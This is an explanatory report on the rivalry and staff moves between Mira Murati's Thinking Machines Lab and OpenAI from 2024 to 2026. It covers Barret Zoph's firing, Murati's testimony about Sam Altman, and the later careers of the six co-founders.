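# Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI: staff moves and rivalry, 2024 to 2026

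## From OpenAI to Thinking Machines, 2024 and 2025

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it in February 2025, and about two-thirds of its first employees had also worked at OpenAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Thinking Machines can be called a spin-off because former OpenAI employees started it, but the term does not imply an ownership tie. Its first product, released in October 2025, was a tool for adapting other companies' models. In *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, Ghaffary (2026) reports that the company released a model of its own in July 2026.

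Moves between the two companies matter more than their number suggests. Much of the craft of training a leading model is unpublished. A few dozen researchers hold a large part of it, and they take it with them when they change employers. Thinking Machines Lab complained in its launch statement that this knowledge is held inside the top research labs. Investors value a young lab by its people, and in July 2025 they valued this one at $12 billion although it had nothing to sell (Reuters, *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*). The press calls young companies with a lot of money and few or no products neo labs.

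Some of the history between the two leaders goes back to November 2023. On the 17th of that month OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and put Murati in his place for the interim; in its announcement, OpenAI (2023) accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within days the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, and five days after the firing Altman was back. Murati's part in the affair stayed in dispute. She told staff that the board had informed her 12 hours ahead, and some of Altman's loyalists thought she should have warned him, as Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, reported. The New York Times reported that she had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board. Murati denied having gone to the board to get him fired, and said she had given feedback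 when individual directors contacted her. (Her sworn account of Altman's conduct belongs to the story of 2026.)

### The departures

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was the first of Murati's later partners to leave the company. He had worked on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* noted that he was also head of alignment science. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Other safety researchers had left that year with complaints, but Schulman wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", in a post that Goldman (2025) quotes at length in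 *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*.

Murati resigned on Wednesday, 25 September 2024. She told Altman that morning and the public a few hours later, according to *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024), but stayed on for a handover. "There's never an ideal time to step away from a place one cherishes", she wrote on X, explaining that she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration". Altman thanked her in a public note. "I obviously won't pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt", he wrote, adding that OpenAI was "not a normal company". In a longer extract from the same note, published in Indian Startup News, he accepted the reasons Murati had given him: there is never a good time, anything slower would have leaked, and she wanted to go while OpenAI was doing well.

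Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, the vice-president who ran post-training, also resigned the same day. Altman told staff that all three had decided independently and amicably, and that OpenAI was announcing the exits together to make the handover smoother. In a note reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, Zoph called leaving "a personal decision", thanked Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and said he would be rooting for everybody.

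Current and former employees, speaking anonymously to Kahn and colleagues, described more conflict in Murati's last months at OpenAI. They said that Altman had pushed out o1, a new reasoning model, before many of the teams under Murati thought it was ready, that she was often caught between researchers and the commercial side, and that she had to smooth over quarrels between Brockman and her staff. Some colleagues also suspected that Altman had not forgiven her for 2023. Murati's spokesperson denied that burnout or management trouble had anything to do with her decision to leave, and OpenAI disputed much of the article. A public statement by Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI founder, gives some support to the reports of friction over o1. He described a "fierce conflict" with Zoph over computing power for the project. The claim that such friction drove Murati out is an inference by other people.

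More staff left in the autumn. McKay reported in *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* that Metz, a senior researcher, left after two years, at about the time Fedus took over Zoph's post-training team. Lilian Weng, who led safety work, left in November. So did Andrew Tulloch, who had been at OpenAI since October 2023, according to The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*.

By then Murati was recruiting. Within a month of her resignation she was talking to investors, who reportedly discussed more than $100 million, although people close to her said she had no clear product in mind, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies. A former OpenAI employee explained the appeal of the new venture: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." In January 2025 Jonathan Lachman, OpenAI's former head of special projects, joined her. Schulman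 then left Anthropic after about five months, and on 6 February Goldman reported, citing two unnamed sources, that he was joining Murati. Neither Schulman nor Murati's company would comment on why, and the alignment work he had given as his reason for choosing Anthropic does not by itself explain why he left so soon.

### The launch of 18 February 2025

Murati announced the company's name, aims and staff on 18 February 2025. Reports that week put the team at about 30 people but seem to differ widely on how many came from OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted "at least seven" among 29 named employees. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker* gave the share as roughly two-thirds. Silicon Republic's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches AI start-up* (2025) gave the number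 as about 20, and Contrary Research as 20 of roughly 30.

The figures are consistent, and the best estimate is that about 20 former OpenAI employees were at the company on launch day. Two-thirds of 29 is 19 or 20. Goldman's seven is a minimum, and it matches the number of former OpenAI employees the article names besides Murati. Jin and Hagey (2025) later reported "more than 20" in the Wall Street Journal article *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*. Their figure may include people who arrived after the launch, since Reuters' sources expected more OpenAI staff to follow.

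The 20 were a small share of OpenAI's staff, which Kahn and colleagues put at close to 1,800 for the previous autumn. But many of them, according to Jin and Hagey, came from the post-training team, which had built ChatGPT.

Lightspeed's investor page *Thinking Machines* lists six of the early employees as co-founders. All six had worked at OpenAI. The other early employees, including the researcher Sam Schoenholz, belong to the wider founding team.

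| Co-founder | Work at OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Role at the new lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Joined in 2018; chief technology officer from 2022, over the teams behind ChatGPT, DALL-E, Codex and Sora | September 2024 | Chief executive |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research; ran post-training | September 2024 | Chief technology officer |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI; post-training, then also head of alignment science | August 2024, for Anthropic | Chief scientist |
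| Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research, with a focus on safety | November 2024 | Co-founder |
| Andrew Tulloch | Machine-learning systems; the first, large-scale training of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | November 2024 | Co-founder |
| Luke Metz | Senior researcher; training infrastructure and evaluation | Autumn 2024 | Co-founder |

Credit for ChatGPT is harder to establish than job titles. TBPN Digest's *Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab with stacked OpenAI alumni team* (2025) describes Zoph and Metz as its co-creators, Silicon Republic describes Schulman as its co-lead, and Smith (2025), in *Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame*, credits Murati with leading the teams behind it. Nobody has published a reliable way to divide the credit among them.

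The launch statement mentioned ChatGPT and OpenAI Gym only as the team's earlier projects and did not name OpenAI as a competitor, but readers could infer the comparison. The founders wrote that they would build systems that work alongside people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". They said existing models were good at programming and mathematics, and promised something that would adapt to the full range of human expertise. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025) took this as a contrast with OpenAI's o1. The founders also wanted users to be able to customise their systems, and promised to publish papers, blog posts and code frequently. On safety, they committed to preventing misuse of their released models, sharing methods for building safe systems with the rest of the industry, and helping outside alignment researchers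 with code, datasets and model specifications.

*Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (Axios, 2025) drew a real contrast between the lab and two rivals, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, the company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It described both as more single-minded about building AI more powerful than humans. TBPN Digest found little to distinguish the lab from its rivals and pointed out that promising to publish code did not commit it to releasing models. The founders' statement partly supports this scepticism, since it also commits them to models "at the frontier of capabilities" in science and programming, which is what OpenAI was building. The difference in early 2025 was one of emphasis, and the lab had no product by which anyone could judge it.

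OpenAI's leaders said almost nothing in public about their new competitor. The launch reports by Axios, Reuters and Goldman include no comment from them, nor does Reuters' report on the July funding. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, the interviewer brought up the famous names who had left and suggested that nobody at OpenAI had signed up to work for a consumer product company. Altman replied that he had wanted to run a research lab and had not expected to run "a big consumer Internet company", without mentioning Murati or her lab.

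### Money, Meta and a first product

The lab raised about $2 billion in its seed round, its first sale of shares to investors. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. Hinchliffe (2025) reported in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* that the amount was a record for a seed round. Press reports valued the company at either $10 billion or $12 billion, depending on whether they counted the new investment. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), from June, used the pre-money valuation, which leaves it out. In July the company announced the post-money valuation of $12 billion, which includes it.

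According to Jin and Hagey, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had by then offered to buy the company. Murati refused, and he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees individually. His main target was Tulloch, who had spent over a decade at Meta before joining OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told Jin and Hagey that Tulloch's package could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's shares. Wired reported that other offers started at $200 million, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called the description of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said Meta had no interest in acquiring the lab. Jin and Hagey also found that OpenAI had tried to hire Tulloch in 2016, when he was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook.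 OpenAI was then offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, and he balked at the pay cut.

Everyone stayed that summer. Murati sent her staff a flattering article about the failed attempt to hire them away, but told them not to gloat because the press was a distraction and they had not yet built a product, two people who saw the message told The Information.

The lab launched Tinker at the start of October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. Fine-tuning a large model normally requires a team to rent a cluster of processors, spread the job across many machines and restart it when one of them fails. With Tinker, researchers write their own training procedure in Python, and the lab's systems handle the rest. At launch it worked with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can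 download and adapt, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. To keep costs down, it uses a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Contrary Research reports that a Stanford group, in early work with Tinker, raised a Llama model's accuracy on chemistry reasoning from 15% to 50%. Tinker suited the people who built it, since fine-tuning is similar to the post-training work many of them had done at OpenAI. It was also a modest product for a company valued at $12 billion, and access was by invitation.

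On 3 October Smith wrote that no employee had accepted Meta's money. By the end of the month Tulloch had left for Meta, the first of the six co-founders to leave. Reuters carried a statement from a lab spokesperson that he "has decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". Coverage of the move, including The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*, brought back the figure of $1.5 billion. The figure comes from unnamed sources describing the summer offer, and it is not documented as what Tulloch accepted in October.

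His exit did not obviously deter investors. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which relied on reporting by The Information, said that by November the lab was seeking up to $5 billion more and that one source mentioned a valuation of at least $50 billion. That would have been about four times the July valuation. The company still had no revenue, according to Contrary Research.

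## January 2026: co-founders return to OpenAI

Thinking Machines was still seeking money at a valuation of about $50 billion as 2026 began. People close to the company said it had struggled for a couple of months to raise the round, according to *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, an issue of the technology reporter Alex Heath's newsletter, Sources. On 14 January, Murati fired Barret Zoph, her co-founder and chief technology officer. Within an hour of her public announcement, OpenAI said it had hired Zoph and two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

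The two companies gave their staff different explanations for the co-founders' move, and most of what reporters learned about the reasons came from anonymous sources. The order of events is much better documented.

### The week of 12 January

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in a memo to staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported a contentious meeting at which Zoph and two others, whom Contrary Research names as Metz and Schoenholz, pressed for Zoph to have more power over decisions. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired*, which summarises the Journal's article, puts the meeting two days before Wednesday's firing, so it also took place on Monday. Simo and the Journal may well be describing the same conversation, although the passages of the memo that reporters quoted do not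 mention a quarrel.

On Wednesday Murati called a company-wide meeting and told staff that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz posted separately on the company's Slack that they were quitting. One unnamed person gave this account to Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo for The Information's *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*. The resignations reportedly caught Murati off guard (The Decoder, *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*).

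Murati gave no public reason for Zoph's departure. At 4:13 p.m. she wrote on X that the company had "parted ways" with him and that Soumith Chintala would be the new chief technology officer. Chintala, who had joined only in November, is one of the creators of PyTorch, a free software library that researchers use to build and train neural networks.

Simo posted at 5:11 p.m., 58 minutes later, and named all three recruits. "This has been in the works for several weeks", she wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quoted the remark that evening. The short interval supports her claim, because OpenAI could hardly have recruited three senior researchers and decided whom they would report to in under an hour.

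On Thursday the press reported that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving. They may have resigned the night before, since Heath wrote that at least a couple of other employees had already quit after a tense meeting on Wednesday. He also wrote that others were in talks with OpenAI and that it was not yet clear how many would leave. The Decoder counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI.

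| Person | Position at Thinking Machines | Departure | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder and chief technology officer | Fired on Wednesday 14 January | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | Resigned on Wednesday 14 January | OpenAI |
| Sam Schoenholz | Member of the founding team | Resigned on Wednesday 14 January | OpenAI |
| Lia Guy | Researcher | Reported on Thursday 15 January | OpenAI |
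| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | Reported on Thursday 15 January | No employer named in the first reports |

Andrew Tulloch had already gone to Meta in October, so three of the six co-founders remained: Murati, John Schulman and Lilian Weng.

Heath found the week "eerily similar" to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. The two events are only loosely alike, because the people who left Thinking Machines had somewhere else to go, and none of the accounts describes a campaign to reinstate Zoph.

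### Two accounts of the firing

Core Memory, a technology publication, first reported that Murati had cited "unethical conduct" when explaining Zoph's dismissal to staff. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, asked Zoph and both companies about it, but each either did not respond or declined to comment on the record. A person with knowledge of the matter gave the same phrase to Palazzolo, who presented the rival versions side by side in The Information's *Thinking Machines’ Personnel Shake-Up*. WIRED reported a more specific allegation from unnamed sources, that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but could not verify it. Heath's newsletter repeated the allegation without that caveat.

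| Claim | Who made it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Murati fired Zoph for "unethical conduct" | Murati, to staff | Core Memory; one unnamed person in The Information |
| Murati fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors | Murati, to staff | One unnamed person in The Information |
| Zoph shared confidential information with competitors | Unnamed sources | WIRED, which could not verify it |
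| Zoph said on Monday that he might leave, and Murati fired him on Wednesday | Simo, in a memo to OpenAI staff | Bloomberg and WIRED; Heath of Sources also saw the memo |
| OpenAI does not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics | Simo, in the same memo | As above |
| The company fired Zoph only after learning that he would leave | Zoph, by name | Statement to The Wall Street Journal |
| The company never gave him conduct or performance as the reason | Zoph, by name | Statement to The Wall Street Journal |

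OpenAI's response is more directly sourced than Thinking Machines' case against Zoph. Several newsrooms obtained Simo's memo, so its wording is not in serious doubt, and Zoph replied under his own name. The case against him comes from people describing what Murati said inside the company. That does not make OpenAI's version true. Simo was defending a man she had just hired, and her statement "We do not share these concerns" gives OpenAI's view of the charge but doesn't show whether anyone there had looked into it.

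Reports differ on what Murati told her staff. One article in The Information says she cited unethical conduct, while the other says she cited poor performance and contact with competitors. The Journal reported an internal statement in which Murati raised problems with both Zoph's performance and his conduct, so each of The Information's sources may have passed on only part of it.

Zoph and Simo both say that Murati already knew he might leave when she fired him, and nothing in her reported remarks to staff contradicts this. They differ slightly on how definite his plans were. Simo wrote in her memo that on Monday he was "considering leaving", while Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company".

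Zoph's talks with a competitor are also hardly in dispute. Simo announced that the hiring had taken weeks. Contrary Research, drawing on press reports, writes that Zoph said he contacted Altman about returning as early as October, soon after Tulloch left. He was therefore discussing a job at OpenAI while he was chief technology officer of a rival, and Murati could truthfully have told her staff that he had been talking to competitors. The job talks are not evidence that he passed on confidential information, which is a much more serious charge.

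Zoph said that at no time had Thinking Machines cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason for his dismissal, and he called any suggestion that it had "false and defamatory". His denial covers only what the company told him. Murati could have given him no reason on Wednesday and then given her staff several, in which case his statement and the leaks from the meeting would both be accurate.

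According to the Journal's sources, Murati asked Zoph at Monday's meeting why he had not been doing his job. If they are right, she raised his performance with him two days before she fired him. The Independent paraphrases Zoph as saying that the company had never cited performance issues to him, which would then be false. In the words it quotes directly, he denies only that the company gave performance as the reason for ending his employment, which is consistent with the Journal's account.

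The accounts still conflict on whether there was any misconduct. Murati reportedly told her staff that there was, and Simo told hers that OpenAI did not share that view. The evidence published that week cannot settle the question, because the charge rests on unnamed sources, some of whom also alleged a workplace relationship, and the only specific business misconduct reported is the alleged sharing of secrets, which WIRED could not confirm. Both explanations of the timing may also be partly true, since an employer who already has complaints about an executive may act on them after learning that he is talking to a rival.

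### The dispute over products and authority

The firing stemmed from a disagreement about what the company should build and who should decide. Contrary Research reports that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that she give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. Zoph was already chief technology officer, so the proposal implies that the title had not given him that authority. Murati replied that she was unhappy with his productivity in recent months.

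Unnamed executives at Thinking Machines told reporters that Zoph's performance had declined since the summer. Zoph disputed that his change of role showed this. He told the Journal that he had spent two months as an individual contributor (a researcher without managerial duties), that managers commonly return to such work, and that he had taken part in several projects. Outsiders can't judge from these accounts who was right about his output. But under the proposal, Murati would have handed control of the technical work to someone she thought was not doing enough of it, so she was unlikely to agree.

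The complaint about direction has somewhat wider support. Heath's sources close to the company said it lacked a clear product or business strategy. Heath also wrote that the company had not been training a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind ChatGPT, in a year when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all made significant gains with theirs. The lab's only product was still Tinker. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that some staff had been frustrated because they could not tell what products the company was working towards.

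The same researcher said that these issues had been resolved more recently, so it is hard to treat them as the immediate cause of the exits. By then, according to The Decoder, the lab planned to release a consumer voice assistant and its own models later in 2026. Zoph and his colleagues may have found these plans too slow or disagreed with them. Press accounts do not report which products they wanted instead.

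Thinking Machines Lab had reportedly first appealed to researchers as an escape from product work at OpenAI. By January 2026, people around the company were complaining that it did not know what its product was. Those who left returned to OpenAI, which released models and applications much faster.

According to Contrary Research, the three had also been talking to both OpenAI and Meta about joining one or the other as a group before they met with Murati to ask for changes. If so, they already had alternatives when they made Monday's proposal, and it is unclear whether they would have stayed had she accepted it. The talks with Meta suggest that they were looking to leave Thinking Machines, whether or not they returned to OpenAI.

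### Zoph's new job and the lab's fundraising

At OpenAI, Zoph reported to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to Zoph. None reported to Mark Chen, the head of research, although all three were researchers. Kahn and Goldman thought this might mean the three wanted to build products and do more applied research than Thinking Machines had allowed.

By 23 January OpenAI had given Zoph his first big assignment, which was to run sales of its AI to businesses. *Barret Zoph to lead OpenAI's aggressive commercial pivot* (Çelebi, 2026) based this on an internal memo obtained by The Information. OpenAI needed help with these sales because its share of business use had nearly halved since 2023, while Anthropic's had risen quickly. Still, the job was far from research, an odd outcome for someone who had run post-training at OpenAI and who, less than two weeks earlier, had reportedly asked for final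 say over technical decisions at another company. He left OpenAI again later in the year.

The former researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman had a more hostile interpretation of the reporting lines: Simo had seen a chance to hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring away its best-known staff. Venture capitalists dislike seeing founders leave, so the tactic would make sense. However, the claim comes from one unnamed person, and Kahn and Goldman do not say whether that person had direct knowledge of Simo's thinking. The same source said the departures were mostly about money, because OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. That would explain why the employees accepted, but it does little to explain why OpenAI made the offers when it did.

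Other evidence about the timing counts somewhat against the claim. If Zoph approached Altman in October, he made the first move before the press reported the $50 billion talks in November. The public announcement came when it did because Murati fired Zoph that day. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to want the three, since they had worked there before and, as Palazzolo noted, the company had just faced months of heavy competition from Google, Anthropic and others. Simo could still have known what the hires would do to a rival's funding round and welcomed it.

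There is stronger evidence that Thinking Machines' standing with investors suffered than that anyone intended to damage it. Several of its backers told Palazzolo on the Wednesday night that the news had taken them completely by surprise, and The Information later described some of them as "rattled". The Decoder pointed out that Murati's own departure from OpenAI in 2024 had been similar. She left while the company was raising money, and many of its employees followed her.

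## Testimony, interviews and further moves, February to December 2026

On 6 May 2026, jurors in Oakland, California, watched a recorded deposition in which Mira Murati made her fullest criticism of Sam Altman to date. She gave this sworn pretrial testimony before Barret Zoph left her company, but the jury saw it almost four months after OpenAI hired him. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, xAI, had sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that it had improperly abandoned its charitable goals to become a business, and he wanted Altman removed.

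Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, dates Murati's deposition to 2025. *Elon Musk Deposes Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati in Lawsuit Over Altman Ouster* (2025), a WebProNews article of 10 October, is the only source for a narrower date, and it says only that the questioning took place "in recent weeks". This evidence is thin, but it is consistent with the deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in the same case on 1 October. Murati probably testified in September or early October 2025, about three months before Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left for OpenAI. She can't have been retaliating for those hires, although she was already running a competitor of OpenAI.

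### Murati's deposition

Murati said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said he created chaos and at times deceived her and others. When a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, she replied, "Not always". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and set executives against one another.

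Her most specific charge concerned the deployment safety board, the OpenAI body that reviews models for risk before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman told Murati OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, she said "No". On this account, Murati accused Altman of making a false statement about whether the model needed review, which is a lesser charge than releasing it without review.

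The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the system behind ChatGPT. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, identified the model in her deposition, which Heath quotes. She said the episode was among the board's reasons for firing him, and that the directors had seen supporting screenshots. Sutskever had included the episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors.

Much of this apparent confirmation from three people goes back to Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that every screenshot in that part of his memo had come from her. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". The screenshots still have some value as evidence, because they date from the time and do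 not depend on anyone's memory. Kwon is best placed to confirm or deny what Murati said about the legal advice.

Murati's complaints about Altman's management also predated the 2023 crisis. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently shared with Altman directly. In it she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was creating chaos, and that pressure from above kept forcing teams to change priorities. She asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others. She was then one of his senior executives and had no company of her own to promote, so rivalry cannot explain these criticisms.

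### Why Murati backed Altman in 2023

Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She testified that she had nevertheless wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification when it fired him. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", she said.

Other trial evidence makes Murati's role harder to judge. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had probably shown her the finished document, though he was not sure. Helen Toner, another director, testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. Yet by the weekend after the firing, Murati was exchanging dozens of texts with Altman about his return, and she was the first to sign the staff letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

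Toner complained that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" when Murati's support could have decided the matter. Toner lost her board seat when Altman returned, so she is not a neutral witness, but the documents support part of her complaint. Murati had said publicly that she did not go to the board to get Altman fired. That may be true, since she could have supplied evidence about him without asking for his dismissal. Even so, the evidence she supplied mattered more to the board's decision than her denial had suggested.

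### Altman's reply and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner while cross-examining him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He said he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His denial was general, and neither article reports him answering the claim about the safety board.

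By 19 May the jury had rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury's findings did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* explained before the deliberations. The verdict does not show that jurors disbelieved what Murati said about Altman, because Musk's case was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, and the defence had also argued that he waited too long to sue.

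### The June interview

Murati spoke about the same events in an interview with Bloomberg in San Francisco on 4 June. It was her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI, according to The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026). She said OpenAI would have "imploded" without her during the five days Altman was absent, and that her decisions had felt clear at the time because she was protecting the mission and the team. But she wished she had pushed for more information, a smoother transition and more transparency.

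When asked whether she still trusted Altman, Murati avoided the question. She returned several times to her concern that a handful of people make the most important decisions about AI. In her view, the industry talks too much about individual leaders' virtues and does too little to make institutions accountable. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, also reports her argument that the industry has too few structural checks, meaning rules and bodies that limit what company leaders can do, whatever their character.

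The GPT-4 Turbo episode gives this argument some support. OpenAI had a body for reviewing new models, but if Murati's testimony is right, a false statement from the chief executive could have kept a model from being reviewed, and the safeguard worked because one executive decided to check. The 2023 crisis is more awkward for her. The board, OpenAI's formal check on its chief executive, used its power to remove him, and Murati helped reverse the decision. She could reply that the board acted hastily and explained itself badly, and her regrets about information and transparency suggest that view. But anyone calling for stronger checks needs to explain when executives should accept a check they disagree with, and The News International reports no specific proposal from her.

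The interviewer also pressed Murati about the researchers who had left Thinking Machines. She played down the departures, saying that a new lab goes through the usual volatility of a startup in a shorter time. This may explain why so many people moved so quickly, but it does not address the dispute over products and authority that preceded Zoph's firing. Another co-founder resigned less than eight weeks after the interview.

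### Where the co-founders went

Lilian Weng announced on Tuesday 28 July that she was stepping down from Thinking Machines. She wrote that the stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed on Wednesday that she was coming back, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026).

Weng will work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, reports that she will lead a research team working on systems that help improve their own training methods and research processes. She previously worked at OpenAI on Dactyl, a robotics project, and later built the company's safety team from scratch. Her safety experience is relevant because systems that contribute to their own development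 may be harder for people to check. But neither report describes her new post as a safety job, so her return is not evidence that OpenAI has strengthened its safety work.

By then Zoph had left OpenAI again, departing in June after five months. In late August Google announced that it had hired him as a vice-president of research. Its spokesman Thomas Schoenfelder said Zoph would bring his expertise in post-training and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to the team that develops Google's Gemini models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) carried the statement and noted that he had joined Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, in 2016. The new job is much closer to his earlier research than the business sales he took on at OpenAI in January.

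Zoph worked for three competing AI companies within eight months. The January hiring now looks less valuable to OpenAI than it did at the time, since Zoph, the most senior of the three recruits, stayed for less than half a year. His departure doesn't help settle why Murati fired him, because 凤凰网 gives no reason for it and a short stay at OpenAI is consistent with either side's account of what happened at Thinking Machines.

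Less is known about Metz and Schoenholz, the two colleagues who went with Zoph. 凤凰网 retold the January move in August and mentioned no later change for either of them. This is weak evidence that they were still at OpenAI, because such articles often leave out later moves. Ramesh, for example, wrote on 30 July that Zoph had returned to OpenAI but did not mention that he had left again.

Andrew Tulloch, the first co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab, has also left Meta, which had recruited him. In September, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his exit until Meta launched its new family of open-source models and its AI assistant, Muse. He had been at Meta for less than a year. Meta's reported 2025 offer was spread over at least six years, so even if he accepted something similar, he is unlikely to have received most of it.

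| Co-founder | Earlier post at OpenAI | Left Thinking Machines | First destination | Latest reported position, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Still there | None | Chief executive of Thinking Machines |
| John Schulman | Co-founder; head of alignment science | Still there | None | Chief scientist of Thinking Machines |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research, post-training | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI, until June | Vice-president of research at Google |
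| Luke Metz | Senior researcher | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI; no later move reported |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research, safety | Announced 28 July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, recursive self-improvement |
| Andrew Tulloch | Machine-learning systems | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta in September; next post unconfirmed |

Three of the six co-founders have gone back to OpenAI, and one of those three has since left again. Meta and Google have each hired one of the six, so the competition for these researchers extends beyond Murati and Altman.

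### Competition in products

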